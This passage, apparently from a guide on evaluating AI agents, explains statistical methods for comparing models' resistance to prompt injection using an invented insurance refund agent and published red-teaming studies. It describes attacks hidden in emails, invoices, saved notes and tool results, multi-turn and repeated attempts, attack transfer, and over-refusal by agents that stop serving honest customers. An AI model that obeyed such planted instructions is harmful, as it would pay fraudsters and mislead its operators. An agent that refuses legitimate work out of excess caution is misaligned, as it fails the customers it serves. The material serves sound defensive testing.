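Real differences are harder to tell from chance in small categories. Cisco's multi-turn test has only about five attacks for most combinations of model and category. One success out of five is a rate of 20 percent, but the Wilson interval runs from about 4 to 62 percent. If the true rate were 20 percent in each of 1,000 such combinations, about seven would still have a measured rate of 80 percent or more, and about 330 would have no successes. Someone who looked only at the extremes would mistake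 these chance results for real weaknesses and strengths. Cisco recognises this and uses categories only to decide what to test next, after combining the results from all 15 models.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 24 comparisons, the p-value has to be below about 0.002. For the three overall comparisons between A, B and C, the threshold is 0.0167, and the p-value for A and B is almost exactly equal to it.

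The Holm method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. If C does far worse than both A and B, those two comparisons will pass easily, and the p-value of 0.017 for A and B will pass too. (This assumes the 500 emails are independent.)

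The insurer can avoid much of this by choosing its main comparison before the test, as it did with its decision rule. It can still look through the other results for surprises. If B seems weak against instructions hidden in attachments, the insurer can write new emails of that kind and test all the models on them.

### Whether the difference matters

A real difference can still be too small to matter. Suppose 300 people a year each try one fraudulent email, and each success costs £200. At 6 percent, A would grant 18 fraudulent refunds a year, and at 9 percent B would grant 27, so choosing A would save £1,800. The confidence interval for independent emails puts the saving between about £400 and £3,200. If A costs £5,000 a year more to run, the saving doesn't justify the extra cost, even with a p-value of 0.017. It might if a single successful email could be copied hundreds of times.

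A difference that isn't statistically significant can also matter. With the related templates, the interval ran from −0.9 to 6.9 points. The insurer can't conclude from this that A and B are equally safe, because B's failure rate could be almost 7 points higher.

Cisco recommends considering whether to hold a release if the success rate for one of its three worst attack procedures or content types rises by more than 3 percentage points. It chose that figure to exceed the largest margin of error on any model's overall single-turn rate, 2.11 points. But each procedure includes only some of the prompts, so its margin of error will usually be larger. A rise from 2 to 4 percent would also fall below the threshold, even though the success rate had doubled. A buyer should base its threshold on the harm it wants to avoid, then calculate how many test cases it needs to detect a change of that size.

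Based on these figures, neither A nor B would meet the insurer's 5 percent limit, since even A failed 6 percent of the time on a single attempt. But the scan did not include the refund tool or any of the insurer's own safeguards, so the insurer uses it only to compare the candidates.

### How many cases to test

To plan a test, the insurer first chooses the smallest difference worth acting on. It also chooses the significance threshold, usually 0.05, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. A common choice for power is 80 percent. With one reply per email, Miller's formula is then approximately:

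number of cases = 7.85 × variance of the paired differences / (smallest difference)²

For each email, the paired difference is 1 if only B failed, −1 if only A failed and 0 otherwise. Its variance is the share of emails on which the models disagree, minus the square of the difference in their failure rates. In the scan, the models disagreed on 7 percent of emails and their failure rates differed by 3 points, so the variance is 0.07 − 0.03², or 0.0691. With that variance, the insurer needs about 600 emails to detect a 3-point difference, compared with about 1,200 without pairing.

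| Smallest difference worth acting on | Unrelated emails | Emails in groups of ten variants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 210 | 590 |
| 3 points | 600 | 1,690 |
| 2 points | 1,370 | 3,820 |
| 1 point | 5,490 | 15,360 |

(The table assumes that the models disagree on 7 percent of emails throughout. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.2.)

Detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many cases. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 requires 969 questions. That number seems to be a mistake, because his formula gives about 727 for a correlation of 0.5 and 969 for a correlation of one-third.

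The insurer could estimate the rate of disagreement from a pilot, but a small pilot will be imprecise. If the models disagree on 7 of 100 pilot emails, the true rate could be between about 3 and 14 percent, and detecting a 3-point difference could take between about 300 and 1,200 emails. It is safer to plan for the high end of that range, or at least for more emails than the best estimate suggests.

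The chance of passing the 5 percent limit needs a separate calculation. A configuration with a true failure rate of 2 percent is good enough, but it has only a 63 percent chance of failing four times or fewer in 200 cases, so the insurer would reject it more than a third of the time. With 500 independent cases, the rule allows 16 failures, and the same configuration would pass about 97 percent of the time.

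## Testing with persistent attackers

So far the insurer has compared A and B on fixed emails, counting only the first reply to each. A fraudster whose first email fails can send it again, answer the agent's reply or write a better email. A model that resists most first emails may still be fooled by someone who keeps trying, so the ranking from a scan may change when attackers persist.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

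In its study of 15 hosted models, Cisco sent each model the same 2,006 prompts, one at a time. It also ran 1,456 conversations across the 15 models, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies, for example by playing a role or rewording a refused request. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent for single prompts and from 7.89 to 88.30 percent for conversations.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
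|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok look the same on single prompts, but in conversations they are the best and worst of the 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also look about equally good on single prompts, but attacks in conversations succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5.

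Nova 2 Lite's lower rate in conversations is odd, because an attacker can always open a conversation with a prompt that works on its own. The likely reason is that the two tests used different requests. The single prompts that worked most often concerned hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while murder was the most successful topic in conversations. The change in a model's rate between the tests therefore reflects both the conversation format and the different requests, so the order of the models within each test is better evidence.

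The conversation rates also don't measure how often a patient attacker succeeds at least once in a conversation. They are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average. For Claude Opus 4.5, a rate of 11.16 percent could mean attackers succeeded in about 11 percent of conversations, if every attack in those conversations worked, or in as many as 54 percent, if no conversation had more than one success.

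Cisco also notes that it tested the models without a customer's system prompt or filters, that it did not recheck the verdicts on which attacks had succeeded, and that its prompts may under-represent attacks involving tools, which the insurer cares about most. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if buyers decide that a model's own safeguards are not enough. Even so, a buyer with only the single-prompt results would have preferred Gemini 3 Pro to Nova 2 Lite, and that might have been the wrong choice.

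### What another attempt is worth

Even an attacker who never changes a word can gain by trying again. Suppose each attempt on a test case has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p differs between test cases, the tester has to apply the formula to each case and then average the results. Applying the formula to the average p gives an answer that is too high, because extra attempts don't help in cases where the attack never works.

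Against one hypothetical model, every attempt succeeds in 6 percent of cases and none succeeds in the rest. Against another, each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success in every case.

| Attempts per case | Always fails in 6% of cases | 2% risk in every case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 6% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 6% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 6% | 86.7% |

The second model looks three times safer on one attempt, but it is worse by the fourth and far worse after 100. The first model's weakness is probably also easier to deal with, because its failures may share a feature that a filter could catch.

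If attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the formula gives the highest possible rate for a given average p. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed that rate, because later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones.

### The figures for Claude Opus 4.5

Results published for several numbers of attempts can show roughly how a model's risk is spread. Gray Swan measured how often attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results as 4.7, 33.6 and 63 percent. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the attacks came from an earlier public competition, and Gray Swan kept those that tended to work on several models. The card charts results for hidden instructions separately from those for a larger set that also includes direct injections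 and jailbreaks, and The Decoder does not specify which set its figures describe.

If every attempt had had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in 38 percent of cases within ten attempts and 99 percent within 100. The actual success rate was fairly close to this at ten attempts but much lower at 100, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

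At least two patterns fit the published figures almost exactly. In the first, each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success in 63 percent of cases and no chance in the others. The success rates would then be 4.7, 34 and 63 percent after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and further attempts would gain the attacker almost nothing. In the second, each attempt has a 7.8 percent chance in 60 percent of cases and a 0.08 percent chance in the other 40 percent, so an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 82 percent of the time. A buyer can't tell from results at 100 attempts which pattern is closer to the truth, and should not extend the curve beyond the number of attempts tested.

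The number of attempts can also affect which model looks worse. Simon Willison gives the figures from Anthropic's chart for two rival models on his weblog. After one attempt, attack success rates were nearly equal, at 12.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.1. After 100 attempts, they were 92.0 percent for Gemini and 87.8 percent for GPT-5.1.

Anthropic later retired this benchmark because its models were scoring close to the maximum. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic uses a newer set of 1,130 attacks on 28 scenarios, also built with Gray Swan.

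| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if risk were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

(The last column is calculated from the first.)

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through public endpoints that may have had some. Any such safeguards would, if anything, have helped the rivals. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. In Anthropic's card, Sol is the most resistant, while attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4 percent of the time on Terra and 43.9 percent on Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time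 on Sol, 3.32 percent on Terra and 2.94 percent on Luna. The companies used different tests, so the insurer couldn't safely rely on either order to choose among the three.

### Counting attempts or counting scenarios

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also shows that an average over attempts can hide how successes are spread across scenarios. Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer's graphical interface. With the model's extended thinking turned on, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded in the coding scenarios and 0.54 percent in the graphical interface scenarios. The coding successes were spread over 13 scenarios, while all the graphical interface successes came from one.

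The attempt rates were similar in the two settings, but the share of scenarios with a successful attack was 33 percent in coding and 7 percent in computer use. That share is more relevant when an attacker has one particular goal. The computer-use figure is very uncertain because the 2,800 attempts covered only 14 scenarios, and one success in 14 gives a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 31 percent.

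For Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, coding was the safer of the two settings. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface with extended thinking on, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. Results from either setting may not apply to an insurer's agent that reads email.

### Persistence that looks like skill

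Chouldechova and colleagues examined another jailbreak comparison that, like Huang and colleagues', used unequal attempt budgets. Each of the 17 methods had about 50 tries at every prompt, while the plain prompts, with no jailbreak added, had only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, the plain prompts worked 31 percent of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain prompts to the same model 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 percent of the prompts. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had scored 88 percent and most had scored below 60. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeating plain prompts seems to have worked about as well as most of the methods designed to break the model.

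This experiment suggests a simple check, although it is not a guide to how current models behave and many of the 160 prompts were not very harmful. The insurer can send each candidate the same undisguised request for an improper refund ten times. If elaborate attacks work no better than this repeated request, the testers have learned how the model responds to repetition but little about how it responds to clever attackers.

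### Attacks written for one model

Repeating a fixed attack still doesn't test a model against an attacker who changes the attack. In early 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much difference such changes can make. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that used Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office tasks, such as reading email, while an attacker tries to divert it with hidden instructions.

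The strongest attack supplied with the benchmark worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on some tasks and tested them on others, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The best new attack worked 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other environments (travel, banking and workplace chat), even though they were not written for those environments.

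The model had resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor did. A buyer who saw only the 11 percent figure could reasonably have thought the model fairly safe, but would have badly underestimated the risk from an attacker willing to study it.

CAISI also tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100 percent, so at least one task must have remained difficult. The tasks varied in seriousness, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately, as the insurer does with its attacker goals.

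Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and newer models resist hidden instructions much better, but the problem with fixed tests remains. Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that adaptive attacks can defeat defences with near-perfect reported results.

### A competition between hundreds of attackers

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is the largest public test of this kind for hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker writes the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds only if the assistant marks an important message as read, leaves it out of its summary, and shows the user no sign of the attack.

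Attackers succeeded on 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other models in between. Over the whole competition, they broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them, so even the lowest rate was not very reassuring.

These attackers had some advantages that the insurer's attackers would lack. They could see the conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked providers to turn off their filters. But the attackers had only one turn with the agent, so they couldn't build up to a request over several emails.

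Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that more effort "always produced more breaks", with no sign of a plateau. This is true of the total number of successful attacks, but people could break the same scenario again with a different text, so a steady rise in the total doesn't show that attackers kept breaking new scenarios. The article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of Gray Swan's products.

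Participants could choose which models to attack, so the models did not face equal effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues reduced the problem by hiding the models' names. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers did not clearly have higher attack success rates. Uneven effort is unlikely to explain a 17-fold gap, but it could easily explain a small one, such as the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3 percent. Those two models were also tested with different settings, since Haiku had its thinking mode on and Sonnet did not.

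### Which attacks transfer

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5, although they worked 25 to 64 percent of the time on other vulnerable models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also concludes that attacks on robust models tend to transfer to weaker ones but not the other way around. CAISI helped with the analysis, so its report is not independent confirmation.

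The exact rates may be unreliable because forty-four attacks is a small sample. Participants also often adapted attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks seem to transfer more readily than they do. Many attacks failed when the team reran them on the model they had originally beaten. An attack that works about half the time on each of several models may not work on all of them, so Dziemian's claim that someone who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything" may be too strong.

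A test that uses only transferred attacks can also rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the weakest model in the competition, but when every model faced the same 2,679 attacks, fewer worked on Gemini (45 percent) than on Qwen3 VL (53 percent) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51 percent).

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 shows a similar reversal. Claude Mythos 5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on the benchmark of transferred attacks, with attack success rates of 2.6 and 5.9 percent within 15 attempts. In a browser test with attacks by professional red-teamers, 29.7 percent of attempts succeeded on Mythos 5 and 0.93 percent on Sonnet 5, both with thinking on and without extra safeguards. The tests differ in both settings and attacks, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal. But a buyer who had seen only one of these tests could have picked the wrong model for a browser agent.

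### Giving each candidate a fair attack

The insurer connects a dummy refund tool to each candidate and hires three red-teamers, who each spend two days on every candidate. One starts with A, another with B and the third with C, because attackers improve with practice and a model they all attacked last would face their best attacks. They don't know which model is which. The insurer also decides in advance when they will stop, so that nobody spends an extra day on a model that seems about to fail.

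The red-teamers work on practice cases and can read every reply. They begin with the attacks that succeeded in the scan, then revise them for the candidate they are testing. When their time is up, the insurer collects the same number of attacks for each candidate and tries them on 200 new cases. At three minutes per email, people would need 100 hours per candidate to make ten attempts on each of the 200 cases, so an attacking model adapts the red-teamers' emails to each new case and revises them after each failure.

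Every email counts as one attempt, whether it starts a new exchange or continues an old one. Otherwise, an attacker who sent nine follow-up messages would seem to have tried only once.

The insurer then runs the attacks written for each candidate against the other two. If an attack written for A also works on B and C, the insurer should worry about it whichever model it chooses. An attack that works only on C reveals little about A. The insurer reports these cross-model results separately from the results of attacks on the model they were written for.

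With attacks written for each model, the share of the 200 cases in which the attacker succeeds is as follows. (These figures are invented.)

| Attempts allowed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 9% | 30% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 24% | 13% | 66% |
| 30 | 40% | 14% | 80% |

A is still ahead on the first attempt, as it was in the scan, but B is well ahead by the tenth. By then A has failed in 48 cases and B in 26, a difference that is unlikely to be chance if the cases are independent. The insurer wrote its rule for ten attempts, so B now has the advantage. The insurer ran the test to 30 attempts only to see how the failure rates would change. A's rate keeps climbing, while B's has almost stopped rising, so B's failures are probably concentrated in a few kinds of email that the insurer can look for.

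The insurer can plot success against money spent as well as the number of attempts, much as FAR.AI did when it estimated the price of a jailbreak. An automated email costs almost nothing, while a day of an expert's time may cost more than a £200 refund is worth. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. If the insurer blocked senders after three suspicious emails, A and B would be equally vulnerable to anyone with a single address, but not to a fraudster with many.

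Ten attempts are probably too few for C, because someone with a private copy could practise for weeks and then send only the email that worked. An attacker could also rent access to A or B, but the provider might notice and close the account. The insurer can allow for this by giving the red-teamers extra time on C and reporting that result separately, so that the main comparison is still based on equal effort.

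None of the three models comes close to the 5 percent limit. They were tested without the insurer's own filter, a check on who is entitled to a refund, or an employee to stop suspicious payments.

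## Testing the finalists inside the application

The insurer now puts each model into the refund agent it plans to run, adds its own safeguards and attacks the whole system. The ranking can change again at this stage, because a safeguard may stop one model's failures and miss another's. Suppose one model obeys hidden instructions in 20 percent of cases, always by trying to pay a new bank account, while another does so in 10 percent, always by granting a believable claim for an overpayment. If the payment software will only pay the account on file, the first model's rate drops to zero and the second's stays at 10 percent. (These figures are invented.)

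### Building a safe copy

The insurer builds a copy of the agent with the system prompt, tools, permissions, filter and approval screen it will have in production. The customers are fictional, and the payment system records each request without sending money. The copy has its own passwords and cannot email anyone outside the test, so a successful attack does no damage.

Each scenario combines a legitimate task with an attack, as in CAISI's tests with AgentDojo. For example, a customer complains about a late payment, and the attached invoice contains a hidden instruction to refund £200. The testers plant attacks through every route the insurer has identified, including the notes the agent saves in customer records. They also run each task without the attack. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding to it, so the insurer should try out its own scenarios before counting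 any results.

The testers restore the copy after each scenario because a malicious note left over from one could cause a failure in the next. They keep the notes during a scenario so they can test attacks spread over several emails.

A simple rule then checks the logs for refunds, changes to records and outgoing messages. The agent's reply is poor evidence, because the agent might deny a refund it has already requested. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes runs in which an agent emailed a report to the right supervisor and then sent a second email to the attacker. A tester who checked only that the supervisor got the report would have missed the attack. GPT-4o-mini made an average of 1.26 email calls in compromised runs and 0.57 in clean ones, so even counting the emails would have helped.

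Approvals are harder to test because staff may be more careful when they know they are being tested. The insurer can mix fraudulent refund requests with genuine ones and ask staff to work through them at their normal speed.

### Three measures to report together

The insurer records how often the agent completes legitimate tasks when there is no attack, how often it completes them under attack, and how often it carries out the harmful action. Any one of these rates can be misleading on its own, as four invented agents show.

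| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful actions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 93% | 2% | It ignores most attacks and does its work |
| 2 | 95% | 91% | 40% | It does its work and often the attacker's too |
| 3 | 95% | 30% | 2% | It stops working when it detects an attack |
| 4 | 45% | 43% | 2% | It is too weak for the job, and perhaps for the attack |

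Agent 3 rarely pays a fraudster, but it could still fail honest customers. If a garage hid an instruction in a repair invoice, the customer who forwarded the invoice would get no help with a genuine claim.

GPT-4o-mini behaved like agent 2 in Wang and Zhang's tests. It completed 90 percent of its tasks under attack but also carried out the harmful action in 53 percent of runs. One defence, which put labels around outside text, cut the share of tasks completed from 63 to 50 percent without reducing the attack success rate.

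### When a model is too weak to be fooled

An attack can fail because the model resists it or because the model can't do what the attacker wants. When Wang and Zhang hid instructions in PDF files, GPT-5-mini had an attack success rate of zero, which could be mistaken for resistance. In all 18 runs, it failed to call the tool that extracts the files' text, so it saw no attacks and completed no tasks. Wang and Zhang could not tell whether the model was at fault or their tool format did not suit it, and they left the model out of the rest of that analysis.

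The insurer can catch this by checking the logs to confirm that the attack text reached the model. The testers can also write an authorised version of each attack, in which a supervisor tells the agent to make the same payment. If a model can't make the payment for a supervisor, its failure to make it for an attacker is little evidence that it resists attacks. The weakness protects the insurer for now, but that protection may disappear when the insurer upgrades the model.

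A low rate can also mean the attack was weak. Wang and Zhang tried to make agents raise their own access rights and succeeded in only 2 of 132 runs across all the models. They think the attack was too obvious, and don't claim the models are good at resisting this kind of attack. If none of the insurer's candidates fails a scenario, the testers should try a better attack before drawing any conclusion.

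### Following an attack through the system

The number of harmful actions doesn't show where an attack got through. Wang and Zhang therefore put a unique code in each planted instruction and looked for it at four stages:

- Exposed: the code appears in something the agent reads.
- Persisted: the agent saves the code in shared memory.
- Relayed: a second agent reads the code from that memory.
- Executed: the code appears in an outgoing action, such as an email to the attacker.

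The 950 runs covered five models, and some runs included no attack. In the main experiments, which used text, every attack reached the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out none of the 164 attacks on them, while DeepSeek Chat v3 carried out 25 percent and GPT-4o-mini 53 percent.

In one experiment, an agent summarised a web page and saved the summary for a second agent. The code never appeared in the Claude models' summaries in 40 runs, so these attacks ended at the second stage. It appeared in 3 of GPT-5-mini's 20 summaries. It passed through all four stages in every run with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek.

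DeepSeek's average of 25 percent combines two very different results. It obeyed none of the 24 instructions that Wang and Zhang placed directly in its memory, but all eight that arrived in tool call results. A buyer who tested only one of these routes would have thought the model resisted either every attack or none. Wang and Zhang suggest that DeepSeek treats stored records as less trustworthy than live results. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the summary experiment the second agent also read the instruction from memory, and all eight attacks succeeded.

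Knowing the stage helps the insurer decide what to fix. If an attack's code turns up in a saved note, the insurer can add a check before the agent saves anything. If it turns up in a refund request that the payment software blocks, the control worked even though the model failed.

Testing inside the application can also stop the insurer from putting its defences in the wrong place. Wang and Zhang tried three defences, separately and together, on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. In the summary and tool-result experiments, every attack still succeeded. One defence, for example, scanned the agent's outgoing queries, but the attacks were in the incoming results.

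Wang and Zhang also think that the Claude models filter out malicious text when writing to memory, but not when reading from it. In a pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted on a malicious summary from another model in two of three runs. But three runs are very few, and in the main experiments the Claude models never obeyed instructions already in memory. The 164 failed attacks are also weak evidence of how the models would handle other attacks, because they were repeated runs of a few scenarios, all with the same kind of task, undisguised instructions and a temperature of zero.

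The insurer can copy the method by putting a different reference number in each attack, then searching the notes and refund requests for that number. A person should read the flagged runs, in case the agent only quoted the number while refusing.

### Anthropic's browser agent with and without safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares several models with and without the same safeguards. Anthropic tested each model as a browser agent against attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The safeguards are probes that scan what the model reads for suspicious instructions and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

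| Model, with thinking on | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

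Attacks succeeded 34 times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Sonnet 5 without safeguards, but almost equally often with them. The classifier may have caused most of that change. *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？*, a Japanese news article from @IT, reports that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6 percent of the time with no safeguards and 16.7 percent with the probes available in November 2025. Anthropic has since extended the probes to more kinds of attack, so they may now be more effective.

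With no successes in 129 scenarios, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3 percent, and it applies only to attacks like these. @IT adds that the red-teamers wrote the attacks to beat Claude Opus 4.7, so someone who studied the newer models and their safeguards might do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the result alongside OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A few weeks later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher had got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run an attacker's code up to 80 percent of the time.

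Safeguards made less difference when the models operated a computer's graphical interface. In that test Anthropic used only the probes, which cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.14 to 5.11 percent of attempts. The rate for Opus 5 without probes was 0.54 percent, so changing the model helped far more than adding probes.

The browser results with safeguards also don't apply to a company that builds its own agent on Anthropic's API, so VentureBeat advises buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to them. If the insurer wanted a classifier like Anthropic's, it would have to build or buy one, then test it.

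### Matching harmful requests with harmless ones

A filter or a cautious system prompt can make an agent turn away honest customers more often. The insurer can measure this with the paired design of Scale AI's *Fortress*, which matches each of its 500 public harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, the harmful prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a past crime, and the harmless one for the history of that crime.

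Three language models judge each reply to a harmful prompt by answering four to seven yes-or-no questions written for that prompt. The majority vote decides each answer. The risk score is the average share of questions answered yes. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the model being tested refuses.

Among the older models on the leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a risk score of 12.96 and OpenAI's o3 has a slightly worse 16.01 (lower is better). That difference is within the margin of error, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21 percent of the harmless prompts and o3 only 7 percent. A model can refuse fewer harmless prompts without having a higher risk score, as Claude 4 Opus did when it refused 2.5 percent to Claude 3.5 Haiku's 13 percent and still had a slightly lower risk score.

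Matching each attack with a similar harmless prompt makes the test harder to pass by accident. For example, an attack might tell the agent to send a refund to a new bank account, while the matching harmless email makes the same request for a customer who has changed banks and passed the insurer's usual checks. A model that refuses every email about a new account will resist all such attacks but wrongly refuse all the matching harmless requests. It would pass both tests if the harmless emails only asked for a copy of a policy.

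The details should also fit the setting. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean adaptation, replaces the American test site Groom Lake with one at Anheung. The insurer similarly uses its own policy terms and the kinds of complaints it receives.

It adds legitimate emails that look alarming. One customer reports identity theft, another describes a death in a house fire, and a third threatens to sue. A fourth forwards a phishing email and asks whether the insurer sent it. This last email is especially useful because the agent has to discuss the malicious instructions in it without following them.

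When the agent refuses a harmless email, the insurer records whether the model or a filter was responsible, because rewriting the system prompt won't help if a filter is blocking honest customers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested agents on biology tasks and found that, in most configurations, providers' filters caused more refusals than the models did.

The insurer also includes a few obvious frauds that any acceptable model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) has a separate set of 15 prompts for this purpose, and states that a well-behaved model should refuse at least 95 percent of them. This check is needed because an agent that approved everything would have a perfect over-refusal score.

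### The insurer's results

The insurer tests each finalist on 200 new attack scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and on 500 ordinary emails without attacks. It runs the attacks first with only its final system prompt and filter, then adds refund limits and approvals. The payment software now pays only the account on file and allows one refund per policy per month, and a member of staff has to approve any refund over £50. (These details and the results are invented.)

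| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | 92% | 94% | 81% |
| Legitimate tasks completed under attack | 88% | 90% | 70% |
| Scenarios with an unauthorised refund, before limits and approvals | 16 (8%) | 30 (15%) | 60 (30%) |
| Scenarios with an unauthorised refund, after limits and approvals | 2 (1%) | 4 (2%) | 6 (3%) |

A now does better than B, whereas B did better over ten attempts in the red-teamers' test. Judging by the logs, the reversal is probably due to the insurer's filter and the new scenarios. A had mostly failed on instructions in the body of an email, and the filter now catches many of these. The new scenarios also include instructions in saved notes, which the filter doesn't check, and B often followed them. The insurer could extend the filter to notes, but would then have to test the new configuration.

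The difference between A and B on legitimate tasks could easily be due to chance. C is clearly worse, which also makes it look more secure than it is. It carried out only 160 of the 200 authorised versions of the attacks, compared with 196 for A and 198 for B. If all 60 of its failures were among those 160, it failed in 37.5 percent of the scenarios in which it could do what the attacker wanted.

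With the limits and approvals in place, the models are hard to tell apart. Even if C failed in both of the scenarios in which A failed, an exact McNemar test on the four in which only C failed would give a p-value of 0.125. To test the controls alone, the insurer replaces the model with a short script that always requests the refund the attacker wants. The limits and approvals stop 176 of the 200 requests and let through 24, or 12 percent, so the controls alone don't explain why A and C failed in so few scenarios.

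The final rate is then the product of two shares:

unauthorised refunds = share of scenarios in which the agent requests the refund × share of those requests that the controls let through

In the 200 scenarios, the controls alone would have allowed 24 unauthorised refunds (12 percent), and A with only its prompt and filter allowed 16 (8 percent). Together they allowed two, which is about 8 percent of 12 percent of the scenarios. The same calculation gives about four for B and seven for C, close to the actual four and six.

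Changing from C to A prevents 44 unauthorised refunds without the limits and approvals, but only four with them. Because the number depends on whether these controls are in place, there's no single right way to divide the credit between them and the change of model. The percentage reductions vary less. A's rate is 73 percent lower than C's without the controls and 67 percent lower with them, and the controls cut each model's rate by 87 to 90 percent.

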